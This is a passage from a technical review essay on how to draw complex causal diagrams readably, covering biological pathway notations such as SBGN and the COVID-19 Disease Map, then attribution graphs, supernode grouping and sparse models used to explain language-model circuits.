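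Blinov, Yang and colleagues (2006), in *Depicting signaling cascades*, objected that even this map left out most of what could happen. They took a much smaller process diagram, with 18 forms and 32 reactions among five proteins, and removed some simplifying assumptions, for instance by letting a pair of receptors separate after gaining phosphate groups. The same five proteins could then produce 356 forms and 3,749 reactions. They argued that dividing the diagram into modules wouldn't help much, because a closed module hides the interactions and an open one is as crowded as before.

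They proposed diagrams that show rules instead of reactions. Under one rule, a protein called Grb2 can bind to a certain site on the receptor whenever that site carries a phosphate group, regardless of the state of the rest of the receptor. This rule generates 312 reactions in their model.

In their reply, Kitano and colleagues said that process diagrams do not have to include every possible reaction, and that the large map was meant to show only those with experimental support. They also pointed out that experimenters want to place their measurements on particular forms of a molecule, which a map showing only rules may not allow. Both sides seem right about different uses. A computer can expand a rule into 312 reactions and simulate them, but a person who wants to check one form needs a map that shows it.

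Kohn's notation can work like a set of rules. In Kohn and colleagues' version of the EGFR map, one line between Grb2 and a protein called SOS stands for at least 16 interactions, because Grb2 can be alone or in any of seven combinations with other molecules, and SOS can have two forms (8 × 2 = 16).

This saves a lot of space but makes the drawing harder to interpret. If one line joins A to B and another joins B to C, Kohn and colleagues allow three readings. On the "explicit" reading, only the pairs A–B and B–C form. On the "combinatorial" reading, all three molecules can also join together, and on the "heuristic" reading they may or may not. The lines are identical in all three cases, so the designer has to say which reading applies. A reader who misses that note could misunderstand the biology despite knowing every symbol.

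### One notation, three languages

Kitano and colleagues had by then formed an international alliance to agree on standard symbols. The alliance published its proposal in *The Systems Biology Graphical Notation* (2009), which names circuit diagrams and UML as examples to follow. The notation (SBGN) has three languages because no single type of diagram suited every purpose. *Promoting Coordinated Development of Community-Based Information Standards for Modeling in Biology* describes the uses of each language.

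| Language | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Process description | Each step that turns one form of a molecule into another | Many of the possible forms, if there are too many to draw |
| Entity relationship | Rules for how molecules affect each other, independent of other rules | The order of events |
| Activity flow | Which activities increase or reduce which others | The chemistry behind each influence |

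Activity flow is closest to the causal diagrams discussed so far. It marks a positive influence with a hollow arrowhead, a negative one with a bar and an unknown one with a diamond. Process description uses a hollow arrowhead for stimulation, a bar for inhibition and a small circle for catalysis (as when an enzyme speeds up a reaction). These marks point at a reaction, not a molecule.

The table gives the number of symbols each language uses to show an enzyme switching on a protein by attaching a phosphate group to it. The phosphate comes from a small molecule called ATP, which becomes ADP.

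| Symbols | Process description | Activity flow |
|---|---|---|
| Molecules or activities | 5 (enzyme, protein without phosphate, protein with phosphate, ATP, ADP) | 2 (enzyme, protein) |
| Reactions | 1 small square | 0 |
| Lines | 5 (two into the reaction, two out of it, one from the enzyme) | 1 arrow |
| Marks for the phosphate site | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **13** | **3** |

A second enzyme can switch the protein off by removing the phosphate. Adding this to the process description diagram takes another seven symbols (leaving out the water that the reaction uses), for a total of 20. Activity flow needs only two more, the second enzyme and a line ending in a bar.

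The process description also makes the sign harder to see. Both enzymes' lines end in the same small circle, because both enzymes speed up a reaction. To see that one switches the protein on and the other switches it off, the reader has to check which form each reaction produces and know which form is active. In the activity flow diagram, the reader only has to tell an arrowhead from a bar. But the arrow would look the same if the first enzyme instead made the cell produce more of the protein, and a researcher designing a drug to block the enzyme would need to know the difference.

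*Translation of SBGN maps* (Vogt, Czauderna and Schreiber, 2013) describes a program that turns process description maps, which were often too big and complex, into smaller maps of influences. Somebody still has to decide what to keep. For example, an enzyme that uses up a substance could become either a negative or an unknown influence on it, so the program lets the user choose. The program keeps each molecule where it was on the page if possible, and links the two maps so that selecting something in one highlights the matching part of the other. A reader can follow the overall influences in the small map and look up the chemistry in the large one.

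Databases have only partly adopted SBGN. By 2015, at least five offered SBGN maps and more than 20 programs supported the notation, according to *Metabolomics, Standards, and Metabolic Modeling for Synthetic Biology in Plants*. *Improving Collaboration by Standardization Efforts in Systems Biology* notes that two other large databases, KEGG and MetaCyc, have their own drawing styles. Neither paper counts maps by SBGN language, so it is unclear which of the three languages biologists use most.

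### Maps within maps

Standard symbols don't make a map smaller, so the large databases also divide the cell's processes by topic. KEGG (the Kyoto Encyclopedia of Genes and Genomes) has hundreds of separate maps. *Databases and Bioinformatics Tools for the Study of DNA Repair* describes them as hand-drawn and including both a global map and maps of particular processes.

Reactome, another database, arranges its pathways in levels. According to *Reactome enhanced pathway visualization*, a reader can start with a textbook-style picture of a broad topic, such as the immune system, and move down to detailed diagrams of single molecular events. Readers who want only the overview can skip the reactions, but an influence that crosses from one topic to another may not appear in full on any one detailed diagram.

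*Metabopolis* reports that researchers still rely on manually designed maps, and that automatic layout takes a lot of computing resources for graphs with more than 500 nodes. A person drawing a map can also give positions a meaning. In the *Atlas of Cancer Signalling Network*, the cell division map has 17 modules in a circle, in the order in which the main molecules act, while the DNA repair map is in layers. This helps because expert readers are likely to look for meaning in the layout anyway.

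### The COVID-19 Disease Map

In 2020, biologists began mapping how the new coronavirus affects human cells. Ostaszewski, Niarakis and colleagues (2021), in *COVID19 Disease Map, a computational knowledge repository of virus–host interaction mechanisms*, describe the result, on which more than 230 people from 120 institutions worked. Despite its name, it isn't one map but a collection of 42 diagrams, with 5,499 elements and 1,836 interactions in total. Dividing the totals by the number of diagrams gives these averages:

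| Source | Diagrams | Elements per diagram | Interactions per diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn separately for the project | 21 | 203 | 64 |
| Reactome | 2 | 245 | 51 |
| WikiPathways | 19 | 39 | 21 |

The elements outnumber the interactions because one interaction can involve several elements, as in the enzyme example. The node and edge counts of these diagrams are therefore not directly comparable with those of the graphs in most reading experiments, where each edge joined only two nodes.

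More than ten years after SBGN was published, the three sources used different drawing programs and file formats. The project converted between formats rather than making everyone draw in the same way. Computers can then search all the diagrams for links between pathways, which partly makes up for dividing the map. They can also compare a diagram with databases of published findings to find what is missing, and use the diagrams as a basis for simulations. In a later study, *Drug-target identification in COVID-19 disease mechanisms using computational systems biology approaches*, the project used its methods to identify possible treatments. Some were drugs already tested against COVID-19, and some were in trials for other diseases but new to this one. The study shows that researchers can get suggestions from a large map without reading it, but it does not show that the new suggestions work.

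Vogt and colleagues warn against treating an SBGN map as a mathematical model that a computer can run. An explicit map in Kohn's notation does define a set of equations, but somebody still has to supply the speed of each reaction before a computer can run a simulation. The standard symbols have met Lazebnik's demand for clear meanings better than his demand for numbers.

### Has anyone tested the readers?

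Few controlled tests seem to have measured how well people read pathway maps. Only two experts, a molecular biologist and a systems biologist, evaluated *ReactionFlow*, an interactive tool for tracing causes through pathways. They tried four tasks and gave encouraging feedback, and one called the display of causality "very cool". The tool's designers regard this evaluation as only a first step, and in other experiments people's preferences have been a poor guide to their performance.

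Even basic design choices lack direct evidence. Murray and colleagues note that pathway maps have many types of edge, some joining more than two elements, so researchers would have to test tapered edges on these maps separately.

The case for fixed symbols, hand-made layouts and nested levels therefore rests mostly on designers' reasoning and database practice. A direct comparison would not be hard to set up, because Kohn and colleagues have already redrawn parts of published process diagrams in Kohn's notation. Researchers could give each version to a different group of biologists and ask them to find all the partners of one protein and predict the effect of blocking it with a drug.

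## How should neural circuit explanations be presented to people?

Neural circuit explanations should probably be presented as small diagrams of grouped features, with some indication of how much each diagram leaves out. Researchers already draw small diagrams, but these rarely show what is missing. Researchers have mostly tested them by changing the neural network rather than by asking readers what they understood.

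### From a language model to a picture

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Many of its neurons are hard to interpret because each responds to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how Anthropic gets from such a model to a readable diagram. They first train a second network to imitate the neurons' work with up to 30 million features, only a few of which are active on any token. They then take one prompt (the text that the model has to continue) and go through six stages:

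1. A program records which features are active.
2. It links each active feature to the later features and outputs that it directly affects, which gives the attribution graph.
3. It prunes the nodes and edges that have the least influence on the output.
4. A researcher explores the rest in an interactive viewer.
5. The researcher groups features with similar roles into supernodes by hand.
6. The researcher draws a schematic, with a box for each supernode and arrows for the main influences.

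| Stage | Nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Full graph, ten-token prompt | About 900 or 2,350 | Up to millions |
| Pruned graph | Often hundreds | Tens of thousands |
| Schematic | About 7 supernodes | Seldom reported |

The first row is ten times the average number of active features per token in each of two models, 88 and 235. The last row comes from *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026), which reports that 15 graphs annotated by people averaged 6.6 groups.

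The strength of an edge between two features is:

activity of the first feature × weight between the two

If a "Texas" feature has an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes "Austin", it contributes 2 to that feature. The contributions along the edges into a feature add up to its activity if the total passes a threshold, so a reader can keep a running total.

The influences add up this neatly only because Ameisen and colleagues hold part of the model fixed, including attention, which moves information between tokens. Each edge therefore applies only to a single prompt. In their 2025 review *The Circuits Research Landscape*, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call the graphs "execution traces". A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general.

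### What pruning removes

Ameisen and colleagues report that pruning typically cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold, while reducing the behaviour explained by 20%. They still describe the pruned graphs as "too much information to interpret all at once". A graph that has 10,000 edges after a 500-fold cut must have started with 5 million, so the largest graphs probably come from longer prompts. For a short prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym, the pruned graphs are much smaller:

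| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness is roughly the share of the influence on the remaining nodes that comes from features still in the graph. Raising it from 0.70 to 0.87 more than quadruples the number of nodes the reader sees.

To decide what to keep, the program ignores the signs of the edge weights and scales the weights into each node so that they add up to 1. It then multiplies the weights along each path from a node to the output and adds up the products to get the node's influence. It keeps enough of the most influential nodes to account for 80% of the total influence, then does much the same for the edges, with a limit of 98%. Ameisen and colleagues chose these limits by hand and call them arbitrary.

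A graph that keeps 80% of the influence can still get the direction of an effect wrong. In the earlier example with 20 minor predators, trapping harmed partridges directly (−0.6) but helped them overall (+0.2), because each predator's route, with two edges of −0.2, added +0.04. Applying the pruning rule to those weights gives:

1. Without signs, the edges into partridges add up to 0.6 + 20 × 0.2 = 4.6.
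2. Each predator has an influence of 0.2 ÷ 4.6 ≈ 0.043. Trapping has an influence of 1, because every path starts there.
3. The total influence is about 1.87, and 80% of that is 1.50.
4. This leaves room for trapping and 11 of the predators.

The nine missing predators contributed +0.36, so the total effect now appears to be −0.16. Real graphs may rarely have so many equally weak routes, but a completeness score can't rule this out, so researchers also need to check a pruned graph by changing features inside the model.

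Ameisen and colleagues switched off features one at a time on 20 prompts and compared each feature's real effect on other features with its influence in the graph. The correlation was 0.72, so the graph was a good guide to which influences were large, but the test did not account for whether they were positive or negative.

### Reading the pruned graph

A pruned graph with 500 nodes and 20,000 edges is far denser than any in the 2020 experiment on finding shortest paths. Even the acronym graph, with 55 nodes, is close to the sizes at which people started to fail at that task.

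Those thresholds don't carry over directly, though, because attribution graphs have directed edges and labelled nodes, and researchers explore them interactively.

In Anthropic's viewer, a researcher can click on a feature for details, trace paths from it, return to features visited earlier and collect the important ones in a smaller graph. To work out what a feature means, the researcher reads passages that activate it and sees which words it makes more likely. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes a public version on the website Neuronpedia. People had generated over 7,000 graphs there by the time of the 2025 review, which shows interest in the graphs but not whether people understood them.

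Patel and colleagues report that annotating one graph can take a researcher one to two hours, even with a good viewer. Experts can also mislabel features. Ameisen and colleagues at first labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5", but it detected a number ending in 6 added to a number ending in 9. They caught the error because arithmetic is simple enough to check every case, which is impossible with a feature for harmful requests, for example.

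### From Dallas to Austin

A much-studied example is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which a model should complete with "Austin". On a very similar prompt, Lindsey and colleagues found that the small model Gemma-2-2B first activated features for Texas and then features that promote "Austin". There were also shortcuts straight from Dallas to Austin. With a box for "capital", the simplest diagram of this has four nodes and four edges:

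- Dallas → Texas
- Texas → Austin
- capital → Austin
- Dallas → Austin

Three edges meet at "Austin", so a reader has to combine "Texas", "capital" and the shortcut to explain the answer. In experiments on reasoning, people could handle that many interacting causes. The diagram also shows that "Texas" isn't enough without "capital".

But it doesn't show how the model's answer would change if one of these parts were missing. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) switched off groups of neurons in another model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which originally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Without a group for capital cities, the top answer became "Texas". Without a group for Dallas and Texas, "Austin" fell to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. A reader could hardly predict either result from a diagram that shows only the top answer.

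Ameisen and colleagues' diagram for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" is better in this respect because it includes a competing answer, "football". Features for sport in general promote both "basketball" and "football", while features related to basketball promote "basketball" and suppress "football". The reader has to combine the two routes, since the first only narrows the answer to a sport and the second determines which one.

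Neuronpedia has a hand-made diagram for the Dallas prompt that groups 21 features into five supernodes. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) compare this diagram with the output of their own program. They started from a graph with 1,182 features.

| | Hand-made | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Features included | 21 | 458 |
| Supernodes | 5 | 8 |
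| Completeness | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Replacement | 0.30 | 0.53 |

Replacement is the share of the prompt's influence on the output that passes through the grouped features. By this measure, the hand-made diagram leaves out 70% of the prompt's influence on the answer, although its completeness score is fairly high. A reader who sees only five boxes and a plausible story can't tell that so much is missing.

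The 21 features do seem to be important. Birardi and Paulo took the equivalent prompts for the other 49 states, suppressed the features for the original state and added those for Texas. The model then answered "Austin" for 38 states with the hand-picked Texas features, 40 with the program's features and none with random features. The test was lenient because the researchers tried several combinations of groups and counted a state as a success if any combination worked.

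### Legible or faithful?

A supernode merges several features into one node, which makes a diagram easier to read but hides the differences between those features. Which differences matter depends on the prompt. For an acronym that includes the word "Digital", Ameisen and colleagues merged three features that respond to "digital" in different letter cases and contexts. Those differences don't matter there, since the acronym uses only the word's first letter. If the prompt were about capital letters, merging the same features could hide the explanation.

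The right grouping also depends on what the researcher wants to show. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes grouped features that are active in similar contexts, and sometimes features with similar inputs or effects. They tried clustering the features automatically, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

The supernode for Michael Jordan shows how much a box can hide. It includes features for the name "Michael", the full name and other celebrities. Some of its features also respond to unrelated things, and one responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan.

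Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour their schematics explain, because the schematics often omit parts that are necessary but dull, such as features that recognise a maths problem. Omitting these parts is reasonable, since readers would learn little from them, but without a measurement nobody knows how incomplete the schematics are.

Sometimes the graph is missing the most important part before anyone simplifies it:

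- Because the method holds attention fixed, it can't explain why the model looked at one token and not another. When a model correctly chose option B for the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to the letter B. It did not show how the model knew that 1945 was right.
- The graph normally shows only active features. A model may answer a question because something switched off its "can't answer" features, which then don't appear.
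- Some influence comes from "error nodes", which stand for whatever the features fail to capture. In one disguised request for malicious software, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so nobody could trace why the model refused.

An easy-to-read diagram of any of these graphs could still leave out what the reader wanted to know. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as one of the risks of mechanistic interpretability.

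### Grouping features automatically

Since 2025, researchers have developed several ways to make supernodes without so much manual work. These three produce quite different pictures:

| Method | Picture for the Dallas prompt or similar ones |
|---|---|
| Probe prompting (Birardi and Paulo) | 8 supernodes |
| ADAG (Arora and colleagues) | Some of 64 groups, joined by the 50 strongest edges |
| Language-model annotation (Patel and colleagues) | 7 or 8 supernodes on average |

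Probe prompting tries each feature on a few related prompts. The program labelled one feature "Say (capital)" because, on other prompts than the Dallas one, it was active on various small words just before "capital". In the Dallas prompt it was active on "is", so from that prompt alone it might have seemed to detect that word. When Birardi and Paulo used groups of features labelled this way to swap one state for another, the model gave the intended capital for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs, compared with 0.7% for random groups. In three other subjects, the success rate ranged from 19% for painters to 78% for books.

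ADAG groups neurons that depend on the same words in the prompt and have similar effects on the output. It is designed to separate neurons with opposite effects, because those effects could cancel out and make an important group look unimportant. With 64 groups, almost no pairs of neurons in the same group had entirely opposite effects, compared with 10% to 23% for three simpler clustering methods. This let Arora and colleagues find a group that suppresses the names of southern capitals. Switching it off raised the probability of "Austin" to 98.4%.

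Patel and colleagues give a language model a description of each feature and ask it to form groups. This method found the middle step, such as Texas, for 97 of 100 prompts about capitals, but its labels were too coarse to explain arithmetic. It also doesn't account for how features affect one another.

Their results also show that a diagram's size is a poor guide to how much it covers. When the language model received only the 50 most influential features, it put 27 of them into about seven groups. When it received the whole pruned graph, it put 208 into about eight. The second diagram would show a reader almost the same number of boxes but cover about eight times as many features.

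Labels can also mislead readers. Arora and colleagues studied a prompt that sometimes gets Llama to give dangerous advice about pills. The table shows how often the advice was harmful when they switched off or doubled three of the groups. With no change to the groups, the advice was harmful 28% of the time.

| Label | Switched off | Doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
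| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The first group does what its label suggests, but the other two do the opposite. Switching off "medication safety deflection" stopped harmful advice completely, and switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled its rate. The labels may describe what the neurons respond to fairly well, but a reader who took them as descriptions of causes would get two of the three wrong.

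Arora and colleagues tested their labels by having a language model predict each group's behaviour from its label. On groups that people had chosen for the Dallas prompt, labels written by a language model scored about as well as an expert's for inputs (0.77 versus 0.78) and better for effects on the output (0.81 versus 0.65). Patel and colleagues also used a language model to judge their groups. Neither test shows whether a person can use the finished picture to predict what the model being explained will do.

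### Making the circuit itself smaller

Another approach is to change the model so that there is less to draw. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. On average, the circuits had about a sixteenth as many edges as those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

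One task was to close quoted text with the same mark that opened it, single or double. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. The model uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text. The diagram leaves nothing out, so it is about as close as any so far to being both legible and faithful.

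A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. In effect, it calculates what share of the tokens so far are opening brackets. Suppose the cutoff for two brackets is 15%. A nested list with two opening brackets among ten tokens has a share of 20%, so the model correctly closes both. If the list grows to 20 tokens, the share falls to 10%, and the model closes only one.

Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that long lists would fool the model in this way, and they were right. Long lists also fooled ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting a failure that nobody had noticed is strong evidence of understanding, although the researchers had spent about a day studying the circuit.

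The diagram of the bracket circuit has only 7 nodes and 4 edges, but it is simplified. The parts it shows have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts left out have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues also chose the three circuits they interpreted because they looked simple. Their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, so the method is unlikely to produce a leading model.

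Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, trained existing models further to use as few attention connections as possible, with only a small loss in how well they predict text.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attention connections in use, GPT-2 | All | 0.22% |
| Attention connections in use, OLMo-7B | All | 0.44% |
| Attention heads needed to copy a letter, GPT-2 | 61 | 9 |
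| Attention heads linking "large" to "small", GPT-2 | More than 40 | 5 |

Attention heads are the units that move information between tokens. The last row is for the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is". Across several tasks, the circuits had 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges after the extra training. This could help with one of the worst gaps in attribution graphs, because a researcher can examine five heads much more easily than 40. However, the smaller circuit explains the retrained model, and the original may have worked differently.

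### Is there always a small picture?

Both approaches assume there is a small circuit to find. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". If so, any diagram small enough to read will be wrong or seriously incomplete, however well designed it is.

Nobody can promise a small diagram in advance, because there are far fewer small diagrams than rules a circuit could compute. Twelve boxes in a fixed order form 66 pairs, and each pair can have no arrow, a promoting arrow or a suppressing one, so there are 3⁶⁶, or about 3 × 10³¹, possible diagrams. Ten features that can each be on or off have 1,024 combinations, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 2 × 10³⁰⁸, possible rules for turning them into a yes or a no. Almost none of those rules can have a 12-box diagram of their own. Training probably favours simpler rules, but we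 don't know by how much.

Even two-digit addition involved 2,931 prominent features in the smaller of Ameisen and colleagues' models. This may be partly because features are the wrong units. Lindsey and colleagues discuss evidence that models represent numbers on a kind of spiral and add them by rotation, and that features split this structure into separate pieces. To find the last digit of 6 + 9 on a dial numbered 0 to 9, you start at 6 and move nine places, ending at 5. The same rule works for all 100 pairs of final digits, whereas a graph of features that each respond to particular pairs needs many more parts. So a circuit that looks too large to read may still have a short explanation, but as an equation or a sentence rather than a node-link diagram.

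### Advice for designers

In the table, "tested on circuits" means researchers tested the advice by measuring or changing real models. No one has tested any of it on people reading circuit diagrams.

| Advice | Status |
|---|---|
| Show only the few groups that matter for the reader's question | Carried over from other diagrams |
| Let readers open a group while its surroundings stay visible | Carried over from other diagrams |
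| Put a short explanation beside each step | Carried over from other diagrams |
| Keep promoting and suppressing features in separate groups | Tested on circuits |
| Change a group inside the model before relying on its label | Tested on circuits |
| Make suppression obvious and show the main rival answers | Conjecture |
| Use the same symbol for a part that recurs in different circuits | Conjecture |
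| Show how much the diagram leaves out | Conjecture |

The experiments on everyday decisions provide good support for limiting each view to a few groups, but whoever made those simple diagrams already knew the right answer. A researcher exploring an unfamiliar circuit doesn't, so the rest of the graph should remain accessible. Nested levels, like those in large biological databases, are a sensible way to do this.

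A diagram needs a clear mark for suppression, such as the bar that biologists use. A designer could also draw important inactive features as empty boxes, each with a bar leading to it from whatever switched it off. Ameisen and colleagues looked for these features by comparing pairs of similar prompts, such as a question about Michael Jordan and one about an invented "Michael Batkin".

Stable symbols would let readers build the kind of chunks that electronics technicians use, but only if the same parts recur across circuits. The evidence that they do is mixed. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that a model completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. Weight-sparse models look more promising. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be interpreted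 individually, far more than in ordinary models. However, a single weight can still play different roles in different circuits.

Diagrams could easily show what they omit. The hand-made Dallas diagram could have a grey box labelled "other features, 70% of the influence", and each supernode could show how many features it contains. A note beside the diagram could say that the diagram applies to one prompt and doesn't explain attention. Readers might ignore these warnings, as people often do, but they would have the information.

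Researchers could test all this advice on readers more easily than they could test advice about most other causal diagrams. They could show people different diagrams of the same circuit, ask them to predict the model's output when one group of components is switched off, and then switch it off to see who was right.
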